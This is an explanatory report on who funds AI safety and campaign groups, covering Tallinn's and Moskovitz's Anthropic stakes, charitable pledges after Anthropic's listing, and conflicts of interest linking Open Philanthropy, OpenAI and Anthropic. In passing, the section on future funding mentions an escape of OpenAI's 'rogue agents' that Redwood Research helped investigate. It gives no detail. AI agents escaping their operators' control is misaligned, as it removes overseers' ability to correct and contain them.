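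ControlAI's strategy is based on the view that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, argues this in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He says policy organisations and think tanks worry too much about respectability because they act as though these people had heard of the risk and needed persuading. As evidence, ControlAI cites its meetings with lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues report that most of the lawmakers they met had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them, and that about half of those they briefed in Britain went on to support the campaign.

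Muehlhauser and Alfour agree that political will is missing, but disagree about whether plain warnings can produce it before a disaster does. ControlAI's success rate is some evidence that warnings can produce at least enough will to get a signature. It's weaker evidence that they can lead to harder decisions, such as accepting a ban that gives up economic and military advantages. Each side also has an interest in its answer, since ControlAI competes for grants and Muehlhauser was defending his team's record.

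Other reasons have less to do with strategy. American private foundations are not allowed to earmark grants for lobbying, so a lobbying nonprofit such as ControlAI is awkward for them to fund. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give most of their money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. A commenter guessed that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures, and that openly criticising Moskovitz would reduce a group's chance of getting any. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure and said that his team regularly found other donors for work Good Ventures would not support.

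Past grants don't settle whether Open Philanthropy drops groups when they start to campaign. It made six grants to FLI, worth $1.9 million together, and the last is labelled 2020. It also recommended $7.7 million over two years for MIRI in 2020, when MIRI still did mathematical research. Both records could suggest that it does drop such groups, but FLI received half a billion dollars in 2021 and no longer needed grants of $100,000. Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global $480,000 in 2026, so he, at least, no longer avoids protest groups altogether, though the sum is tiny beside the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit that year.

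### Gifts that leave no clear trace

The figures above understate some flows and count others twice. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose holder recommends grants while the institution that runs it makes the payments, so grant records name the institution. SFF has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. InfluenceWatch lists that foundation among FLI's funders, but the entry does not show which account holder was behind the money. SFF publishes its recommendations, so Tallinn's gifts through it are easy to find, but other account holders at the foundation do not have to publish theirs.

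American charities file public annual returns but may withhold their donors' names. Lobbying nonprofits can pass money to the political committees that spend on elections, which hides the original donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that this practice is not uncommon in Washington and that groups on both sides of the AI debate use it. Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant, and the bulletin's author could not say how much of its unpublished giving went to AI safety.

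Double counting inflates the totals. The bulletin counts Coefficient Giving's money for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and would count it again when BlueDot makes its own grants. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' figures causes the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports one research group's commitments for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, and most of that $30 million would also appear in the funders' own figures. FAR.AI's supporters also include the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

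Recommended grants can also exceed what is paid. Of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025, about $9.7 million consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave first. FAR.AI's share of that round was $919,000, of which $719,000 was a pledge. MIRI had the largest grant of any campaign group in the round, but 87% of it was pledged, so it could have shrunk to $215,000 if nobody else had given.

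## What investment records show about funders' stakes in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the funders behind PauseAI Global's 2026 grants, were among Anthropic's first investors. Tallinn has often admitted that it is contradictory to warn about AI while financing it. Critics take the contradiction as proof that the funders don't want a halt, since few people want to halt a company they partly own. The strength of that inference depends on what the funders own and how much of it they would lose in a halt.

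### DeepMind and Anthropic's first two rounds

Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates his fear of AI to March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. He became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, a late 2026 profile in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, reports that he bought into two of its funding rounds and ended up with about 1%. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, so his share would have fetched roughly $6.5 million. The sale made DeepMind a Google subsidiary, in which former minority shareholders have no vote.

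Anthropic began after Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, led by Tallinn. Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit grant-maker, also invested. Ámbito and NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* both give a valuation of about $461 million, while CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives $623 million. Either figure is less than a thousandth of the company's current value.

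Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and at the time effective altruism's most famous donor, led it through his trading firm, Alameda Research. He put in about $500 million and received non-voting shares. Tallinn invested again, and Forbes, as cited by CzechCrunch, estimates that he spent about $60 million over the two rounds.

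FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, who had promised his fortune to charity, of defrauding its customers. In 2024 the people winding up the exchange sold the Anthropic shares he had bought. They sold them in two large blocks for about $1.3 billion, to help repay FTX's creditors. An Abu Dhabi state investor bought the largest part of the first block, and the other buyers were financial firms. The stake was close to 8% of the company. Even if later funding rounds had diluted it to 2%, it would have been worth more than $20 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing.

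### The stakes after the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the proposed range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next morning. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, called it the biggest flotation ever. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Excluding options and other claims that had not yet become shares, the value was about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

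Tallinn's holding is an estimate. American rules require a company to name its directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and he seems to own well under 5%. Forbes put his stake at 1.15% after the private funding round of May 2026. It was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid. At $83 a share, that value implies about 188 million shares. The table multiplies that number by later prices, and does the same for the 1.67 billion shares that Anthropic's seven founders kept after the listing. The founders have promised 80% of those shares to charity.

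| Share price | Date | Tallinn's estimated stake | 80% of the founders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $59 | private round, May 2026 | $11.1bn | $79bn |
| $83.00 | offer price, 18 November | $15.6bn | $111bn |
| $111.50 | first trade, 19 November | $21.0bn | $149bn |
| $97.17 | close, 19 November | $18.3bn | $130bn |
| $88.91 | close, 20 November | $16.7bn | $119bn |

On 24 November the shares traded below $83, so everyone who had bought at the offer price was briefly losing money. Founders and holders of more than 0.5% may have to wait up to a year before selling, and Forbes's estimate puts Tallinn in that group. On the first day of trading his wealth was about $22.4 billion, $21 billion (94%) of it in Anthropic shares.

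No early backer sold shares in the offering itself. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders would sell 23,648,646 shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, according to the prospectus, each of the seven founders would sell 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to exactly that total.

Moskovitz's stake is harder to establish. Anthropic named him as an investor in 2021 without giving an amount. NDTV Profit reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy, in which case the stake belonged to the charity rather than to him. He reportedly moved his Anthropic shares, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, he can no longer spend the gains on himself, but a fall in the share price would still leave less money for grants.

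Tallinn has other AI investments. Ámbito lists a stake in SpaceX that was worth about $250 million at the end of 2025 and perhaps $400 million after SpaceX went public. He invested in 2021, when SpaceX was still a rocket company, but it now contains Elon Musk's AI business. FLI, of which Tallinn is a director, refuses money from that business and from Anthropic, and he owns shares in both. He also put $20 million into Situational Awareness, an investment fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and he backed Conjecture, the start-up from which the campaign group ControlAI grew.

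### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The argument assumes that an AI start-up with well-known founders will raise all the money it wants. If an investor who is worried about safety takes part of a funding round, less worried investors get a smaller part. The company has the same budget, so it moves no faster, and one of its owners cares about safety. According to Ámbito, before the 2021 deal Tallinn asked Amodei to find competing offers from venture capital firms, so that he would be replacing another investor and not adding to the total.

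An investor who worries about AI keeps out less worried investors only while holding the shares. FTX's creditors had no reason to care who bought the shares FTX had held. Tallinn will face a similar choice when his lock-up ends, because the shares he needs to sell to fund safety work will go to the highest bidder.

Tallinn also invested in AI firms to gain access. He told the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev that he did so simply to be present and talk to people. At Anthropic, he preferred to have someone he trusted on the board rather than sit on it himself, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served as a director until 2024.

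Tallinn's shares now give him almost no formal power over Anthropic, so any influence he has depends on people there choosing to listen to him. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, a company belonging to the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Each founder's ordinary shares add another 1.6% of the votes, so Tallinn's smaller holding would carry a little over 1%, and the founders can win general votes without him. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot.

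The remaining reason is the money. Tallinn describes his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He has given away between $140 million and $150 million for work on AI safety, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. He said on LessWrong that about half of his giving did not appear on his public list.

By the time of the Semafor interview, Tallinn thought the plan had failed. FLI had just published its letter asking for a six-month pause, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded had signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company never signs petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between the companies' private worries and their public reluctance to act on them. He still rated Anthropic far above its rivals on safety and credited it with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. But he was no longer sure that anyone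 should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train them.

"Plan A failed" is a judgement about influence. It does not affect the argument from displacement, which was never that investing would stop anybody, or the argument from proceeds, because there were hardly any proceeds in 2023. People familiar with the 2021 investment told CNBC, according to NDTV Profit, that Tallinn did not expect to make money from it. If they were right, raising money for safety research was at most a minor reason for buying the shares. It has become the best part of his case because the shares went up, and nobody should credit him with foresight or accuse him of greed for that.

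### Objections, and Tallinn's answers on LessWrong

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital cash anticipated Bitcoin, also had a chance to invest in Anthropic and turned it down. He wrote on LessWrong that he had not wanted to signal approval of the company's plans or get personally involved in something he thought made extinction more likely. He also expected that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

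Tallinn agreed with much of this. He wrote that the signal had worried him too, and that he had discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. But he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he acknowledged that the difference might still appear.

He was less willing to accept that his money had sped AI up. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capital would have funded Anthropic from the start, as it did other companies that broke away from OpenAI. He conceded that this answer has a weakness under functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Each worried investor can truthfully say that the company will get its money anyway, but if they all invest for that reason, they will have funded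 the company between them.

Dai, whose refusal had prompted the concession, did not want this support. He thought decision theorists understood such cases too poorly to apply the theory to real choices. He also thought people reason so differently that one person's decision rarely represents anyone else's. His own reasons, common-sense ethics and conflicts of interest, hold up whether or not the theory does.

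Critics in the same discussion thought Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn answered that the founders would have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. But he conceded that being able to point to "aligned" investors had plausibly helped the founders recruit their first staff, and that he believed the founders had wanted to keep the profit motive of venture capital out of their early strategy.

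Those admissions weaken the displacement argument more than he allowed. If the founders preferred his money because it came without pressure, and his name helped attract talented people, he gave them things a venture capital firm could not have. He had asked Amodei to find other offers, but that test covered only the money. The extra freedom may have made the company more careful, as he hoped, or it may simply have made it stronger. He saw this difficulty in 2021, when he thought it was "great" to have a company so focused on safety but also called its creation "proliferation".

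One commenter defended the general approach, arguing that when people who fear AI refuse to work at the leading companies, the main effect is to leave those companies to people who don't, and any slowdown is small by comparison. This is a better defence of taking a job at Anthropic than of owning shares in it, because an engineer can influence how a system behaves and a shareholder with 1% and no board seat mostly can't.

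Tallinn argues that his investments work as a hedge. The faster AI advances, the more money safety work needs and the richer he becomes. If AI stalls, he has less to give, but safety work also needs less. He admitted that he could not be certain of the overall effect. He wrote that not knowing whether an action does net good or net harm comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides on its grants, and that he finds it miserable.

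He also remarked that his policy roughly matches those of Moskovitz and FLI. This seems to imply that FLI has moved part of its cryptocurrency windfall into AI shares. If so, the richest of the campaign groups has some of the same exposure as its co-founder, though the remark is too brief to show how much.

### The money still to come

The listing made several charitable pledges worth very large sums, at least on paper. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences, and Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. The founders hold almost identical stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to the filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

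According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Anthropic describes the pledges in that filing as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom. The founders could keep their pledges without giving up control, because each stays in the company that holds the special voting share as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing.

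So far the founders have sold about 1.4% of their shares, for some $280 million each before fees. The value of the rest depends on the share price. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion, close to the value of his shares at the end of the first day of trading. At the offer price they were worth less than $20 billion.

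Separately, Anthropic has promised 5% of its equity to a Public Benefit Fund, which could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Prior (2026), in *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit*, valued that stake at roughly $100 billion, based on a rumoured $2.2 trillion listing. Sataua used the last private price and estimated about $50 billion. At the actual offer price, the stake is worth around $70 billion.

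Staff have also made pledges. In its early years Anthropic matched employees' gifts of shares three to one, for up to half of an employee's grant, and such gifts usually go into donor-advised funds. Employees cannot take back shares they have put into these funds, whereas founders can still revoke their pledges. Employees can decide which charities benefit and when, and American law sets no deadline for giving the money away. The prospectus lists 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the permanent right to vote them. They were worth about $384 million at the offer price.

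Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Some of that money may already be going to charities without any public record.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the largest stake. It owned about 26% of the company in June 2026, worth roughly $220 billion, according to a briefing from AI Coachella Valley (2026). That valuation came from a private funding round in March. The foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, so it is more exposed to a halt in AI development than Tallinn is, and the campaign groups want to stop the company it controls.

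In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe added these sums together and estimated a total of about $370 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave much the same annual figure in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

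The assumption that donors will spend a tenth a year is generous. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is less than half of one per cent of its assets. If all the new donors spent at that rate, the $370 billion would yield about $1.7 billion a year. Donors often start slowly and speed up, so annual spending will probably fall between $1.7 billion and $37 billion, but the higher figure is not a safe forecast for the near term.

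Coefficient Giving expects to attract some of it. Smith describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger told him that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much its new donors would give, since they are individuals who will decide for themselves. Coefficient was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, and Berger said that it had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025. About half of the $2 billion is a one-off payment to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If spending on AI really passes $1 billion, the other half would leave nothing for farm animals or science, so the $2 billion figure, from early September, is probably too low.

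Redwood Research, which helped investigate the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The money behind such grants has so far come mostly from Facebook shares. TNW concludes that if the next round comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the budget for checking on AI companies will shrink whenever their shares fall, perhaps just when the checks matter most.

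This is the reverse of Tallinn's hedge, and which approach is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, there will be less danger to guard against, so the cut in funding will do little harm. If the shares fall because an AI system has caused a disaster, safety groups will lose money just when governments finally ask for their help. If the shares fall because campaigners have won a halt, the research they had hoped to do during the pause will lose much of its funding.

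Even a small fraction of the new wealth would transform the campaign groups' finances. One per cent of $37 billion is $370 million, eight times what FLI spent in 2025. But a donor whose fortune consists of Anthropic shares may well prefer to fund research, which doesn't threaten the value of those shares, rather than protests against the company.

### What a halt would cost a shareholder

Suppose a funder has $1 billion, with $600 million in shares of one AI company and $400 million in other assets. Governments agree to slow AI down, and the company's share price halves, leaving the funder with $700 million. If it gives away 5% of its assets every year, its annual grants fall from $50 million to $35 million. A second hypothetical funder, also with $1 billion but no AI shares, loses nothing and still gives $50 million a year.

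The first funder has a motive to oppose the slowdown even if its managers don't care about money. They may sincerely believe that their grants reduce the danger from AI, and so see losing $15 million a year in safety funding as harmful to humanity. People who reason this way don't notice any conflict of interest, so it is hard for them to correct for one.

The assumption that a halt would halve the share price is a guess, but a plausible one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal. At that rate, a valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times annual revenue, so most of what investors paid for is growth that has not happened yet. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, and would owe most of that money even if governments forbade it to train a larger model. At first-day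 prices, halving the share price would have cut Tallinn's wealth from $22.4 billion to about $11.9 billion, a much heavier loss than the one in the example.

A pause might conceivably help a company that was already ahead, by stopping its rivals from catching up while it went on selling its existing models. A shareholder could then support a pause out of self-interest. Shares can therefore give a funder a motive to support or oppose a pause, depending on its terms and the company's position when it begins. Anyone who explains a funder's behaviour by its shares has to say beforehand which behaviour they expect from a shareholder.

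Tallinn is an exception to the prediction that funders with large stakes in AI companies will avoid campaigns for a halt. He had nearly all his wealth in Anthropic in 2026, and he gave PauseAI Global about $1 million. But the grant was tiny relative to his stake, which gains or loses about that much when Anthropic's share price moves by half a cent. He would not have given PauseAI anything if he had been trying to protect his fortune, though he might have given much more if he had put halting AI above it.

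Buterin does not fit the pattern either, since his money comes from cryptocurrency and he still objects to FLI's political campaigning. A person without any AI shares could have Muehlhauser's reasons for preferring quiet policy work. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to FLI stop just before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but Buterin's gift to FLI explains the timing at least as well as that investment does.

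Amodei, who owns more of Anthropic than Tallinn does, called for slower development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, according to CzechCrunch. His call could reflect an investor's interest in rules that suit the leading company, or fear of what he was building.

A better test will come when the lock-up ends, by November 2027, and Tallinn can sell his shares. He has not announced what he will do with the money. If he sells most of the shares, a halt will cost him little and he can pay for campaigns on a scale no group has seen. If he keeps them, his income for safety work will still depend on the company he once feared would spread the technology, and his critics will have a stronger case.

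## What careers, marriages and shared homes show about social ties

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, first met Holden Karnofsky, who built the organisation, because Daniela Amodei got him to come to San Francisco. Karnofsky left in 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, after about fourteen years of working with the couple. By then Amodei was president of Anthropic and Karnofsky's wife. Moskovitz told the story of that first meeting and thanked her in a reply to Karnofsky's farewell post, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024).

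Anyone can estimate what a halt in AI development would cost a shareholder from the size of the holding, but personal ties are harder to weigh. A marriage or a shared house gives people access to each other, and people who live together often come to share assumptions and judge each other's projects leniently. But a tie alone can't show whether one person persuaded the other, or which one did.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

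In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

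Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains its grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy expected more from the partnership than from anything OpenAI would buy with the money. It thought a few industrial laboratories would probably decide how transformative AI turned out, and that a funder with a place inside one could do more than a funder of outside research. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. Another hope was to give safety researchers better careers in industry. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the larger deal.

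Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in 2017, in two sentences near the end of its explanation. The ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the laboratories worth getting close to. It didn't explain whether Amodei and Christiano had stood aside from that judgement, or how it had otherwise handled the conflict of interest.

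The size of the OpenAI grant also drew attention. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI must have wanted something else if the money meant little to it, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. The first commenter on the essay disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations.

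Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant partly by saying that it disliked supplying too much of any organisation's budget, and that OpenAI, unlike most groups working on AI risk, had plenty of other money. That is a fair reason for giving a small institute less, but it doesn't answer Hoffman, because a grantee that hardly needs the money has little reason to obey the donor. A participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says OpenAI's Sam Altman simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in, "no worries if not". If that is right, Open Philanthropy didn't buy its board seat or gain much power over OpenAI.

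Karnofsky served until 2021, and little is known about what he achieved there. During his term, Daniela Amodei and her brother both became vice presidents of the company he helped oversee, and at the end of 2020 they left to found Anthropic. Another participant in the forum discussion wasn't sure what people could legally reveal, and thought it hard in any case to prove that a director had changed a board's decision.

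The grant raises a similar question about who influenced whom, and Karnofsky's living arrangements fit two answers equally well. When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed, because laboratories might one day have to keep dangerous breakthroughs secret. By March 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Karnofsky's housemates may have brought his argument to OpenAI, their employer. Alternatively, OpenAI's researchers may have reached that view on their own, and the housemates may then have convinced Karnofsky that the laboratory was sound.

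People from AI safety had access to the top of OpenAI, but they lost when they used it against Sam Altman, the chief executive. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, and in November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner lost her seat.

The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few that Open Philanthropy has left public. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, staff had to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant, and until August 2017 the public could read many of these reports. Open Philanthropy then generally stopped publishing them and removed most of the old ones, saying that some intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to understanding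 a grant. The privacy argument is reasonable for romantic relationships, but without the other reports, outsiders can't tell whether the ties in the OpenAI disclosure were exceptional or ordinary.

### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky, who is married to the president of an AI company, gave his marriage as one reason for leaving Open Philanthropy in 2024. He no longer did much work on grants, and he thought the organisation would benefit if nobody wondered what part he played in its funding decisions. He kept his board seat for the time being and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. There he worked on ways to spot dangerous AI capabilities early and on what companies should promise to do when they appear, including pausing development if protections weren't ready.

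One reader pointed out that this could make the conflict worse, since Karnofsky would now be influencing national policy, and guessed that he was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money in a pause. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important votes. He thought selling wouldn't help much anyway, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran. He asked people to weigh the conflict for themselves and to judge his arguments on their merits.

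He also wrote that "the world would pause AI development if it were all up to me". This is some evidence of sincerity, because a person protecting the family's wealth would have little reason to tell everyone he met that he favoured a pause. It is weak evidence, though, since the decision was never going to be his. In practice, he worked for a system in which companies carry on until a warning sign appears. He also wanted regulation stricter than the companies' own rules. He thought that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares if it had any effect. Someone who feared AI and owned no shares could hold the same views, but so could someone who had been slightly influenced by his wife's position without noticing.

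Karnofsky has acknowledged that possibility. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict of interest or to suggest that it wasn't affecting his views. He added his wife's holdings in Anthropic and OpenAI to a post that had left them out, but declined to give the amounts. He also complained about people who infer his opinions from his marriage. He is right that the inference is poor, and readers can look at what he has written about Anthropic to see whether he agrees with it.

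In January 2025 Holden Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic. The company didn't announce it, and the news came out the next month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for which safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases more powerful models. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, not to his wife or brother-in-law. So a founder of Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, now helps write the safety rules of a company that his wife and her brother lead, and in which she holds a fortune. This is a serious conflict of interest, and it matters to anyone who relies on those rules. We can infer much less from it about Coefficient Giving, which he no longer runs, and almost nothing about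 protest groups.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Critics who think effective altruists control Anthropic often point to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five independent trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

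All five of the first trustees, appointed in 2023, had some connection to effective altruism or its charities. One was Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate. The table lists everyone who has served.

| Trustee | Known for | Link to effective altruism | Still serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | global health | former managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded | yes |
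| Kanika Bahl | running the health charity Evidence Action | GiveWell has directed money to her charity | no |
| Zachary Robinson | running the Centre for Effective Altruism | leads one of the movement's main organisations | no |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | former adviser to Open Philanthropy | no |
| Jason Matheny | running the research institute RAND | once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extinction risks | no |
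| Richard Fontaine | national security | his think tank has had Open Philanthropy grants | yes |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | law and foreign policy | led Carnegie when Karnofsky worked there | yes |
| Ben Bernanke | chairing the US Federal Reserve | none known | yes |

The link has weakened a good deal. Bahl and Robinson left when Cuéllar arrived, and Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026. Of the four who remain, only Shah has worked for an organisation at the centre of the movement. He was the speaker whom a Stop AI protester called a murderer, so the protester evidently didn't regard him as an ally. Cuéllar is linked only by acquaintance. Karnofsky praised him in 2024 for taking the biggest AI risks seriously, and it would be unsurprising if Karnofsky had recommended him, but there is no evidence that he did.

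The trustees' choices for the board don't look like a movement promoting its own members. Anthropic credits Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL.

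It is also unclear how much power the trust has. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic has since disclosed some of them in its listing documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer from the rationalist community, concludes that the founders can overrule the trustees with the employees' support. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. His complaint, nearly the opposite of the critics', is that too few of its members have AI risk as their main concern.

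Anthropic's founders, who hold a special voting share, are a better example of social ties that come with power. Two of the seven are siblings, and some of the group met more than a decade ago, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

### Conferences, campuses and fellowships

Ties like these are less surprising given the institutions that produce them. People who worry about AI and live in the San Francisco Bay Area tend to meet early in their careers and keep meeting. Many read the forum LessWrong as students. The nonprofit that runs it also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley where researchers from AI companies, funders and their sharpest critics attend the same events. Robinson's Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Global conferences, where students can book half-hour meetings with people who might hire or fund them.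 Shared houses are common, partly because rents are high.

People also find jobs through the same networks. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism in Oxford, runs a job board for people who want to work on pressing problems, and it has listed jobs at both AI companies and nonprofits. MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors for a few months. Its mentors have come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI. Fellows may go on to train models or to draft a treaty that would stop such training.

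The community has argued about whether it should send people to work at the companies at all. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board because he no longer trusted the company with people who wanted to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours kept listing the OpenAI jobs it thought bore directly on safety and security. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2017 that its partnership with OpenAI would open up such careers, and it did, though many of the people who wanted them for the sake of safety now think they were a mistake.

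The field is so small that the number of connections proves little. Suppose a funder and a company each employ 100 people from this scene, and each pair of people across the two has a 1% chance of having once shared a house, an employer or a fellowship. Among the 10,000 possible pairs, there would be about 100 ties without any coordination. A tie becomes interesting when it connects someone who makes a decision to someone who gains from it, as Karnofsky's did in 2017.

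### Staff who spoke out

Some of the people who took these jobs have become effective critics of the companies. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. Six withheld their names, The Hill reported. They asked the companies to drop any agreement that forbids criticism about risk. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose his shares. Because of such agreements, an ex-employee's silence is poor evidence that they were content with the company.

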